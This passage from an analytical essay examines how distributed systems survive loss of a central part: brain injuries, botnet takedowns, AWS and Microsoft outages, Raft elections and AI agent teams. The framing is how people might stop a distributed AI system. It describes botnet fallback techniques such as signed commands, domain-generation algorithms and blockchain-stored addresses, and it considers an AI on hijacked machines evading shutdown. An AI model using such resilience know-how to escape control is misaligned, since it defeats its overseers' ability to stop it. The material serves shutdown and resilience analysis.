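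The comparison between hemispheres and brainstem is imperfect, because the six adults in the American study had surgery as children and then had years to adapt, while a stroke is sudden. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a somewhat closer comparison, a middle-aged man who had one hemisphere disconnected after a massive stroke and was high-functioning six years later. He is only one patient, and others may have done much worse, but his case makes it harder to attribute survival with one hemisphere entirely to a child's ability to adapt.

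The critical part of the brainstem isn't quite a single point of failure either. Patients with a very small injury on one side stayed conscious. The review *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes coma as the result of combined injuries to a network that keeps the brain awake, rather than damage to one cluster of cells. Some of that network can recover. After researchers cut off the blood supply to part of the brainstem in an experimental model, connections between the arousal areas and deeper parts of the brain grew stronger as consciousness returned.

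### Living tissue that stays asleep

Patients with a disconnected hemisphere provide another test of whether the cortex can keep itself running. Surgeons leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply but cut its links to the rest of the brain. For *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in ten awake children before and after such operations. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected and three a large part of one. Afterwards, activity on the connected side looked like wakefulness, while the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, which could persist for years.

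The cortex still had a blood supply and most of its internal wiring, but it did not stay in a waking state. The operation doesn't show how much losing the brainstem's input contributed to this, because it also cuts links to the senses, the other hemisphere and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Any of these losses might contribute to the sleep-like state.

Bauer's team got a seemingly different result. In eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to study, they still found activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active during daydreaming and remembering. But Colombo and colleagues point out that coordinated activity of this kind can continue in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. An isolated hemisphere can therefore keep its pattern of connections without being awake. Neither study can rule out some form of awareness, since a disconnected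 hemisphere cannot report it.

The brain evidence supports the limited conclusion that processing can be spread across a large system and still depend on a small part that keeps the system running. That part needn't do the processing itself. Losing it can stop more activity than losing a much larger part, as with the inference company that the ten translating agents share. The evidence doesn't show that every distributed system has such a part, and an octopus arm can still move without the brain. To tell whether a system has one, someone has to find out what each member depends on.

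### Where the comparison with software fails

Organisms can't be copied or restored from a file. Brain cells soon die without oxygen, and when an octopus dies, what its brain had learned about a maze is lost, and no surviving arm can rebuild it. An AI system's operator can save the weights and the agents' notes on several computers, then restart the system elsewhere. Even a computer that loses power usually keeps the files on its disk. Losing a centre may therefore be less permanent for software than for an animal.

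Comparing a group of AI agents to a bee colony can also make the group look more resilient than it is. Every worker bee has her own body, nervous system and small store of food, so the queen's death doesn't stop any worker immediately. AI agents that all rely on one inference company have no such reserve.

The time limits for recovery also differ. A colony that loses its queen has about six days before its last larvae are too old to become queens, but a saved copy of an AI model doesn't expire. Any recovery deadline for software comes from something else running out, such as the translating agents' three weeks of prepaid credit.

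## Police operations against criminal botnets

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected with malware so that they can control each machine remotely, usually without its owner's knowledge. Botnets resemble groups of AI agents more closely than brains or bee colonies do, because their members run software that someone can save and reinstall. Police and companies have attacked botnets for well over a decade, leaving a public record of what each operation hit and how soon the criminals returned.

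An infected computer, or bot, keeps running when it loses contact with its operators, but it stops receiving orders and has nowhere to send the passwords it steals. Most takedowns therefore attack the botnet's communication and leave the bots running.

### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, every bot reports to one command server. *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (Peterson, 2014), a sworn statement by an FBI investigator, describes this layout as very simple to operate but very vulnerable, because separating the bots from the server frees them from the criminals.

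Other botnets put layers of machines between the bots and the operators. Waledac, which appeared in December 2008, had ordinary bots at the bottom, relays in the middle and a few central servers at the top that supplied commands and spam templates. If police find a relay, the operators can replace it, and the servers behind it may stay hidden.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots, called a peer list, and gets orders and updates from them. Command usually remains centralized even though communication is spread across the bots. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, examined 12 variants of peer-to-peer malware and found that nine used digital signatures. In those nine, the operators sign each order with a secret key, and the bots reject any order without a valid signature. Even an outsider who controls all the traffic can't give the bots new orders without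 the key.

Five of the eight malware families studied also used some central servers, for example to collect stolen data. Shutting down these servers usually had little effect, because the operators could use the peer-to-peer layer to direct the bots to new ones.

### GameOver Zeus and its fallback

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011 and stole banking passwords. The FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). The largest theft Peterson knew of was a transfer of $6.9 million.

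Its bots exchanged orders and updates with their peers. The operators promoted several thousand of the more dependable bots to proxy nodes, which relayed commands to the rest and passed stolen data to the gang's servers. The gang's bookkeeping was much more centralised. Peterson describes a server in the United Kingdom that hosted a password-protected website with a ledger of hundreds of fraudulent transfers, which recorded dates, company names and amounts.

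The malware also had a fallback for bots that had gone seven days without an update. They first tried a few addresses stored in their code. If those failed, they used a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produced 1,000 new website names every week. The operators had the same formula, so they could register one of the names and put a server there for the bots to contact. One of the people behind the 2014 operation told Krebs on Security (2014) that the operators had already used this method when a faulty version of the malware could no longer update through the peer network.

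Earlier attacks on the botnet had failed. In the first, researchers corrupted the peer lists, but they didn't know about the proxy nodes, through which the bots could still reach the operators. The gang studied the attacks and hardened the network. By 2014, the investigators had been studying the botnet for two and a half years.

The investigators had to attack the peer network and the fallback together because the gang could have used either one to recover. If the investigators had corrupted only the peer lists, the gang could have registered a name from the next weekly list and used it to send the bots a fresh set of peers. Blocking only the names would have left the peer network working normally. Because one unblocked name was enough for the gang, the investigators had to block every name on every list, about 52,000 a year.

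The operation began on 30 May 2014. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), an account by a security company that took part, describes three coordinated steps:

- The investigators worked out the formula, listed the names it would produce and had them redirected to a sinkhole, a server that receives the bots' traffic in place of the criminals.
- They spread a false peer list through the network, which steered the bots to the sinkhole and kept the gang from adding new peers.
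- They took the gang's own servers offline, so that the operators could not fight back in the first few hours.

The investigators had prepared for a counterattack, but none came. They found it hard to tell when they had won, because nobody could see the whole botnet. They had to watch it for a while and infer from the lack of changes that their control was stable.

### How many machines, and what happened to them

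Estimates of the botnet's size varied widely. Peterson estimated that 500,000 to one million computers were infected, with about 250,000 active at any given time. Rossow and colleagues had seen about 140,000 distinct bots in one day in November 2012. CrowdStrike reported more than two million quarantined machines within a week of the takeover and called that a lower bound. A total collected over several days will exceed a count at a single moment, especially when up to 25,000 new bots join in a day, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

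By July, all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the investigators' server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014). Owners and internet providers had reduced the number of infected machines by 31 per cent. More than two-thirds therefore still had the malware, but the criminals could no longer use it.

On 10 July, six weeks after the operation began, the security company Dell SecureWorks found a new version of GameOver Zeus in spam emails. This version had no peer-to-peer layer, and its bots looked for central servers using a new formula that produced 1,000 domain names a day. The servers were hidden behind a network of hijacked machines that another criminal group rented out. Dell SecureWorks took over one of the domain names, and 177 infected computers contacted it in 12 hours.

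The new version of Gameover Zeus had infected almost 10,000 devices by late July, according to Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down*, or about 4 per cent of the 250,000 machines active at any one time in the old botnet. The operators still had their skills and could find new victims, but they couldn't reach their old bots and had to start again with a design that was easier to attack.

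### Mapping and disrupting peer-to-peer botnets

In 2012, *SoK* tested how well the peer-to-peer botnets then active could resist mapping and disruption. Some of the researchers worked for CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks, which both later helped with the GameOver Zeus operation.

The team mapped the botnets in two ways. A crawler contacts a bot, requests its peer list, and repeats this with each machine on the list until it finds no new ones. A sensor gets its own address onto many peer lists and waits for bots to contact it. The sensor finds more machines because many infected computers are behind a home router or firewall that lets them contact other machines but blocks unsolicited incoming connections. The table gives results from 24 hours in November 2012 and the team's findings on redirecting each botnet to a sinkhole.

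| Botnet | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor | Fallback | Redirecting the bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 8,244 | 912,090 | None | Very difficult |
| GameOver Zeus | 8,306 | 193,495 | Weekly list of names | Temporary unless the fallback also goes |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (one of four networks) | 88,804 | 443,039 | None | Feasible with sustained effort |
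| Kelihos, version 3 | 1,877 | Not measured | Names that lead to infected machines | Relatively easy |

The Sality sensor received messages from 110 times as many addresses as answered the crawler. Some machines changed address during the day, so the real gap is probably smaller, but anyone who relied on the crawler alone would have badly underestimated the botnet's size. Andriesse, Rossow and Bos point out in *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets* that a defender with no command server to attack depends heavily on an accurate map of the botnet. The map should also show whether well-connected bots link mainly to one another. Yen and Reiter write in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* that earlier botnet models ignored this.

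Defenders redirect a botnet by replacing the entries in its peer lists with the address of a sinkhole, a server they control. If this works, the distributed network becomes a centralised one with the sinkhole as its hub. Sality resisted this because each bot rated its neighbours by how reliably they answered and replaced only those with low ratings. The team's sinkholes answered reliably enough to earn high ratings, but they couldn't displace other highly rated peers from the lists kept by bots behind firewalls.

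The researchers also tried isolating single bots by destroying their peer lists. Bots that accepted contact from outside recovered quickly because other bots still had their addresses and contacted them. A bot behind a firewall could stay isolated forever unless it had a fallback. Whether a member can rejoin a damaged network may depend on which other members still have its address, as well as on what it has stored.

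Every botnet in the study was vulnerable to at least one form of attack. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families even though it was fairly easy to redirect in principle. A botnet's long life is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to disable, because it may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

### Emotet's return

The Emotet botnet first appeared in 2014, and other criminals came to pay its operators to install ransomware or password-stealing programs on infected computers. Police took control of its infrastructure in January 2021 (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021), after a two-year investigation across eight countries (DW, *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware*, 2021). ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* put the number of servers at several hundred. Police then redirected the victims'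 computers to servers they controlled, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*.

Control of the servers also let the police send software to the bots. German federal police used Emotet's update system to deliver a file that cut contact with the criminals and removed Emotet from the machines on 25 April. This operation went further than the one against GameOver Zeus, which had left owners to clean up their own computers. But the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

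In mid-November 2021, about nine and a half months after the seizure, researchers noticed that a botnet called TrickBot was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The groups behind the two botnets had long worked together, and Emotet had previously installed TrickBot on many of the computers it infected.

Emotet could return because the police had removed its servers and bots but not everything needed to replace them. Some of the people behind it were still free and could produce a new version of the malware. Ukrainian police had identified two participants and raided a residence, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), but this didn't end the group. TrickBot then supplied the infected machines that Emotet lacked. Even a perfect map of Emotet would not have shown this route to recovery, because TrickBot was a separate botnet.

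The group could also afford new servers. Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021), traced $10.5 million that the group had moved through one virtual currency platform in two years. Over the same period, the group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure, less than a twentieth of that sum.

The rebuilt botnet was smaller at first. By March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, whereas the US Justice Department had attributed more than 1.6 million infections to Emotet in the nine and a half months before the seizure. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the new botnet had been running for only about four months, but the operators had not recovered everything they had lost.

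### Glupteba's addresses on a blockchain

The Glupteba botnet had infected about a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021). Google and its partners removed around 63 million Google Docs files that had distributed the malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts, 908 cloud projects and 870 advertising accounts. Google also worked with hosting companies to take down command servers and sued the alleged operators.

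Much of this effort aimed to stop the botnet from gaining new victims, which it did through the files and advertisements. Losing the servers affected it less than it would have affected an ordinary centralised botnet. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through a backup on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that nobody can edit afterwards.

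A Bitcoin transaction can carry up to 80 bytes of other data, which is enough for a short encrypted address. Glupteba's bots found the address of a new command server by searching the ledger for transactions linked to the operators' accounts. The operators could therefore keep control of every infected machine despite losing their main servers, according to The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* (2021).

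Investigators were able to block GameOver Zeus's fallback because domain registries can redirect a name, but no registry can withdraw a Bitcoin transaction. The transaction contains only a server's address, though, so the operators still need a working server there. Anyone who has reverse-engineered the malware and can decrypt the message can look for that server too. Defenders can disrupt the botnet by taking the server down, but they have to do this again whenever the operators publish a new address.

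The operators were back by June 2022 with an "upscaled" campaign, according to Vumetric's *Glupteba Botnet Continues to Thrive Despite Google's Attempts to Disrupt It* (2022). That November, Google announced a court victory over them in *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* and said the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 per cent. Both accounts can be true, because a gang can launch a new campaign with far fewer machines. However, Google was measuring the results of its own operation, and its figure doesn't separate the effect of the lost servers from that of the deleted files and accounts.

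### Operation Endgame

Emotet had recovered with TrickBot's help, so it made sense to attack several such groups at once. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign supported by Europol, did this in May 2024. It targeted IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee and other malware that criminals use to install more malware. Europol reported that police made four arrests and took down or disrupted more than 100 servers. Police also gained control of over 2,000 domain names.

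A year later, police targeted successors that had appeared since the first round, along with some older targets. They took down about 300 servers and 650 domain names and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people. One target was QakBot, which the FBI had already taken over and removed from infected machines in August 2023. Another was DanaBot. The security company Zscaler found a new version of it in November 2025, about six months after the operation. Another round of Endgame that month took down 1,025 servers linked to the password stealer Rhadamanthys, the remote-control program VenomRAT and the Elysium botnet. Greek police arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT.

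Recovery can be much faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and the US Justice Department disrupted Lumma, a password stealer that Microsoft had found on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July, the security company Trend Micro was seeing attacks at close to their earlier level.

The number of servers seized has risen with each major round of Operation Endgame, but this measures the size of the police operation rather than its effect. Emotet's operators spent little on servers compared with the money they moved. A better test would track the number of infected machines before and after each round, and compare the change with that for similar malware the police did not target.

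### Do takedowns work?

Critics of takedowns can point out that Emotet, Glupteba, DanaBot and Lumma all came back. Takedowns may also teach criminals to build better botnets. When Krebs raised this objection, one of the GameOver Zeus investigators agreed that it had happened with that gang, but said some of the gang's changes were overreactions that introduced features the investigators later used against it.

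The case for takedowns rests on the money a gang loses while its botnet is down. Emotet's $10.5 million over two years averages about $440,000 a month. At that rate, nine and a half months of inactivity would have kept more than $4 million from moving through that one platform, over eight times what the group had spent on infrastructure in two years. This estimate is rough, because money moved is not the same as profit and the operators may have earned money in other ways in the meantime. It does suggest that an interruption can cost a gang much more than replacing its servers.

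On balance, the record suggests that takedowns interrupt botnets and often shrink them, but don't reliably end them. Whether that counts as success depends on the kind of harm. Banks and their customers benefit from every month in which a gang steals less, but an interruption would help much less against a system that could do irreversible damage soon after its return.

All these botnets also depended on people who wrote the malware, paid for servers, found partners and decided to start again. Researchers redirected the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, for example, but a third was soon running. Rossow and colleagues suspected that Kelihos was itself the successor to Waledac, and Waledac to an earlier botnet called Storm.

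In April 2017, Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian, while American investigators took over the Kelihos botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice likened the operation to the one against GameOver Zeus. Levashov later pleaded guilty and admitted running the Storm, Waledac and Kelihos botnets. For years, technical attacks had disabled his networks one after another, but he had remained free to build the next. Kelihos did not make another major comeback after his arrest, but the takeover happened at the same time, so the arrest alone cannot be credited.

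Arrests depend on where the operators live. American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running GameOver Zeus, and the FBI offered $3 million for his capture, according to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*. He has never faced trial in the United States. The botnets in these cases could repair some of their connections automatically, but they needed people to rebuild them after a successful takedown. An arrest would do little to stop an AI on hijacked machines that could write new malware and find new servers without human help.

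## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Unlike botnet operators, who build in backups because they expect police to attack, cloud companies do so mainly to guard against accidents. Yet on 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one automated process at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted services for more than 14 hours without an attack. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* lists Slack, Zoom, Snapchat and Signal among the hundreds of apps and websites that went down. Customers of the British banks Lloyds and Halifax also lost access to services.

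AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that should not all fail together. The fault occurred in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular region.

### How the database lost its address

The fault cut off DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DNS returns a list of addresses for load balancers, machines that distribute requests among many servers. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, so software keeps the list up to date.

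AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of this software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. The Enactor copies the plan into DNS. Three Enactors did this job independently in three zones, so that one could fail without stopping the updates. The outage began with an unlucky sequence of events:

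1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
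5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. All the addresses disappeared, and the system was left in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes happen to act in a certain order. Having three Enactors didn't help, because all three followed the same procedure and wrote to the same record. The fault even required a second Enactor, since it occurred when one overtook another. AWS reports no failure of the database's own servers, but other programs couldn't find them.

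### Why recovery took twelve more hours

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Full recovery took AWS almost 12 more hours, because the unreachable database had disrupted other systems that did not return to normal on their own.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
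| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers trace the failure to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 5:28 am | New virtual computers start to launch again, but many lack network connections |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | New virtual computers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | The virtual computer service recovers fully |
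| 2:20 pm | The last main services recover, and AWS counts the outage as over |
| 4:05 am, 21 October | Engineers restore the last stalled data warehouses |

The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software holds a lease on every physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that relied on DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. Virtual computers already running carried on normally, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

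When the database came back, the software tried to renew leases on a huge number of servers at once. This took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the management machines, which cleared the queues.

New virtual computers could then start, but the system that sends them their network settings had a large backlog. Automatic health checks tested machines whose settings had not yet arrived, marked them as faulty, and later marked them as healthy again. Each change took load balancers out of service or put them back. The extra work slowed the health checks and triggered automatic failover between zones, which removed more capacity. The failover was meant to avoid broken machines but had been removing working ones, and connection errors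 stopped once engineers turned it off.

### What stopped and what kept running

The effects depended on what each service used DynamoDB for. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, recovered from the database failure but had trouble again when the health checks went wrong. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed.

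Some dependencies crossed regional borders. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not use one common type of login to query Redshift, a data warehouse, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups through a service in Northern Virginia, wherever the customer's data was. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a subsystem that held account information returned invalid responses, which locked out legitimate customers. The designers had prepared for the subsystem to fail to respond, but not for invalid responses.

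Suppose each of the ten translating agents had been running on its own virtual computer in Northern Virginia, with its own copy of the weights, and they had kept their list of pages in DynamoDB. During the outage, they would have lost this shared memory for nearly three hours and been unable to add replacement machines reliably for about 14 hours. But all ten could have kept translating throughout, so causing the outage would not have been enough to stop them.

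### How a group replaces its leader

Switching to a second copy of the data is risky, because a machine that stops responding may not have failed. If only the connection between the two machines has broken, both may accept new data and end up with conflicting records. Many systems avoid this by requiring a quorum, usually a majority of the machines, for every decision.

Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, describe a widely used method called Raft. A group of servers keeps identical copies of a log of commands. One server is the leader. It receives each new command, sends it to the others, and treats it as final once a majority of the servers have stored it. The leader also sends regular signals called heartbeats. If these stop, the others replace it:

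1. Each server waits for a heartbeat up to a time limit that it picks at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds.
2. The first server to reach its limit raises the election number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each server votes only once per election, for the first candidate that asks. It refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.
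4. A candidate with votes from a majority of the full group becomes leader and starts sending heartbeats. If nobody wins, the candidates wait for new random times and try again.

A group of 2f + 1 servers needs a majority, f + 1, to keep running, so it can lose f servers but halts if it loses one more. With five servers, f is 2, so the group survives the loss of any two, including the leader. Losing three halts it, even though the other two still work. A sixth server would not help, because a majority would then be four and the group could still lose only two.

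Two working servers out of five have to stop because they have no way to detect whether the other three have failed or are out of reach and still making decisions. In a cluster of 2f + 1 servers, a majority is at least f + 1, so any two majorities share at least one member. Two candidates therefore can't both win the same election. The overlap also preserves the data, because once a command is final, at least one voter in every later election has it and will reject any candidate that doesn't.

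Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group, under conditions that made split votes more likely. When all the servers used the same time limit, they repeatedly started elections at the same time, and choosing a leader took more than 10 seconds. Varying the limits by 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With a 50-millisecond range, the slowest of 1,000 elections took 513 milliseconds. An attacker who destroyed only the leader of such a group would have stopped it for at most about half a second.

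These were crashes in a small test group. Raft assumes that a failed server stops, so it offers no such guarantee if someone hijacks a server and makes it send false messages. It also can't help if programs lose the address of the whole group, as happened with DynamoDB.

### Three copies and one shared cause

The arithmetic of backups usually assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a system has three copies, works as long as one of them does, and each copy has a 0.01 probability of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

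0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now add a shared cause, such as a faulty update or a deleted address record, that disables all three with probability 0.001. The total becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The shared cause is only a tenth as likely as the failure of any one copy, but it makes total failure a thousand times as likely. A fourth copy would hardly change this result, while halving the probability of the shared cause would nearly halve the risk.

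A shared cause is also hard to notice beforehand. It would raise each copy's daily failure rate only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Total failure would occur about once every 2.7 years instead of once every 2,700 years, but any given year would still have a 69 per cent chance of passing without one. One year without a total failure is therefore weak evidence that the copies are independent.

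These probabilities are invented, as AWS has not published real ones for its Enactors. The same reasoning applies to quorums. If each of Raft's five servers has an independent 0.01 probability of failing on a given day, the group loses three or more on about one day in 100,000. The same shared cause would raise that to about one day in a thousand.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A year later Microsoft had an even longer outage, in which failover helped to spread the fault. On 12 November 2026, servers began to freeze in the network gateway through which users connect to Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces an explanation by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive.

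The defect came from an update that Microsoft began installing in July. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect could freeze a server under heavy load, especially a newer machine with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they mostly used machines with fewer cores.

About 15 hours before the outage, the messaging service Teams had switched to this gateway from another. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Microsoft (2026) considered this combination normal even at the busiest time of day in North America, and said it would have caused no disruption without the defect. But when servers froze, the system redirected their users to healthy servers, which then became more likely to freeze too. This was an overload cascade like those Motter and Lai had modelled. The barriers between groups of servers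 also failed, and in less than two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding.

Restarted servers froze again as soon as the waiting users reconnected. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and put it back into service. Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and some British hospitals cancelled operations. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

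Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage because Teams could move back to a second gateway, which Microsoft had built differently and which did not have the fault. Email did much worse because Exchange Online had no second gateway to use. This is good evidence that a differently built backup can survive a fault that disables many identical machines. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to divide the gateway's capacity into smaller sections so that a failure affects fewer users.

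### When drones hit the data centres

Unlike the October 2025 outage, the disruption to AWS in March 2026 came from physical attacks. Drones struck two of the three zones in its United Arab Emirates region, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. According to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*, cloud providers design for the loss of one data centre, and the loss of two strained the backups. A quorum group with one server in each of the three zones would have halted, because it needs two working servers to continue.

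The third zone kept running, but The Nation Thailand's *Drones strike three AWS data centres in UAE and Bahrain* quotes AWS as saying that some services there had problems "due to dependencies on the affected zones". AWS prioritized restoring its storage service and DynamoDB because many other services needed them, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

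Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It also could not recover data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what services spread over several zones could withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Customers had to recover from copies in other regions. The drones did permanent damage in one part of the world, whereas the DNS fault was temporary but blocked some Redshift logins worldwide.

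### Finding a hidden centre in advance

The attackers in the Gulf needed only the locations of some buildings, but the weak point behind the October outage would have been much harder to find. Even AWS, which wrote the software, owned the machines and had access to the logs, discovered the race condition only after the database had become unreachable.

That weak point was only partly hidden, because AWS's engineers had built EC2's management software to use DynamoDB and presumably knew that losing the database would affect it. They had apparently not foreseen that a delay in one Enactor could empty the address record, or that lease renewals would then overwhelm the software. The Redshift defect is a clearer example of a hidden centre, because it made queries in distant regions depend on Northern Virginia.

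An attacker outside the company would usually know less than its engineers. A map of AWS's machines would show three Enactors in three zones, which looks well distributed. Even someone who knew about the fault would need a way to slow one Enactor at the right moment, or permission to change the address record directly. A regulator can demand documents and question engineers, but a company can't disclose a dependency it hasn't noticed. Any list of dependencies also goes out of date as software changes. For example, an inspection of Microsoft's gateway in June 2026 could not have found a defect introduced in July.

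Past outages provide clues. After an earlier failure in Northern Virginia, AWS (2021) disclosed that an internal network hosted its monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services, and parts of the software that controls EC2. In February 2026 a clean-up job at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to withdraw every address block in one service. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers reversed the change. Address systems, login services and the software that starts new machines are therefore sensible places to look for a centre. The exact faults are less useful to an attacker, because companies try to fix the faults they know about. AWS, for example, switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

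An operator can also search for hidden centres by turning off one part at a time in a drill and watching what else fails. A regulator could require such drills, while an attacker who tried the same thing would risk being detected. Drills would be a good way to find a dependency like Redshift's, but they are less likely to find a fault that occurs only with unusual timing or a particular mix of machines and traffic.

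A known hub may still be the wrong one to attack. Removing DynamoDB's address interrupted banking apps and call centres, but every virtual computer already running stayed on. A regulator who removed the address to stop an AI system on those computers would have harmed many bystanders and might not have stopped the AI.

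## Teams of AI agents with and without a coordinator

If the AI on those computers were a team of agents, it might have a hub of its own. Many teams have a coordinator that assigns the work and combines the results. Researchers have estimated how much of a team's ability comes from its coordinator by giving the same tasks to teams with and without one.

### Five ways to organise a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five layouts:

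- A single agent does the whole job.
- Three independent agents each attempt the job without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- A central coordinator directs three workers, which exchange messages only with the coordinator, for up to five rounds.
- Three peers discuss the job for three rounds, with none of them in charge.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

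They tested these layouts on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. The six sets of tasks covered finance questions, web searches, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software bugs and command-line jobs. Anthropic withdrew one model before the tests on the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, layout and task set. Every layout had the same tools and, on average, the same budget of about 4,800 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The members of a team had to share this budget, so a team couldn't win just by doing more computation.

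### Where coordination helps

Central coordination helped most with the finance questions, where it raised the average score from 0.349 for a lone agent to 0.631, a gain of 80.8 per cent. These questions are easy to divide. One worker could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A lone agent had to do this work in sequence and covered less.

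In Minecraft, coordination cut the score from 0.568 to 0.282. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Dividing so few steps among workers gained nothing, and the extra messages used up the budget.

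The most reliable pattern in the data was that extra agents helped less, and often hurt performance, once a single agent could score above about 0.45. This suggests that a coordinator will matter less on a given task as models improve. Newer models fit the pattern on web searches. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 alone and gained 7 per cent from the best team layout, while two Gemini 3.0 models scored 0.36 and 0.34 alone and gained about 40 per cent.

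### What a team loses with its coordinator

These scores give a rough measure of how much ability a team would lose with its coordinator:

share lost = 1 − (score after the loss ÷ score with the coordinator)

If the finance team fell back to a lone agent, its score would fall from 0.631 to 0.349, a loss of about 45 per cent. This percentage is smaller than the 80.8 per cent gain because it is measured against the higher score.

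A team that loses its coordinator might fall back to a single agent, but the remaining agents might also communicate as peers or continue separately. The table shows the same calculation for all three possibilities, with a minus sign for a loss.

| Tasks | Score with a coordinator | Change if peers take over | Change if one agent works alone | Change if three agents work separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
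| Finance questions | 0.631 | −3% | −45% | −13% |
| Web searches | 0.319 | +9% | 0% | −35% |
| Minecraft crafting | 0.282 | +18% | +101% | −40% |
| Office work | 0.621 | +7% | +1% | −10% |
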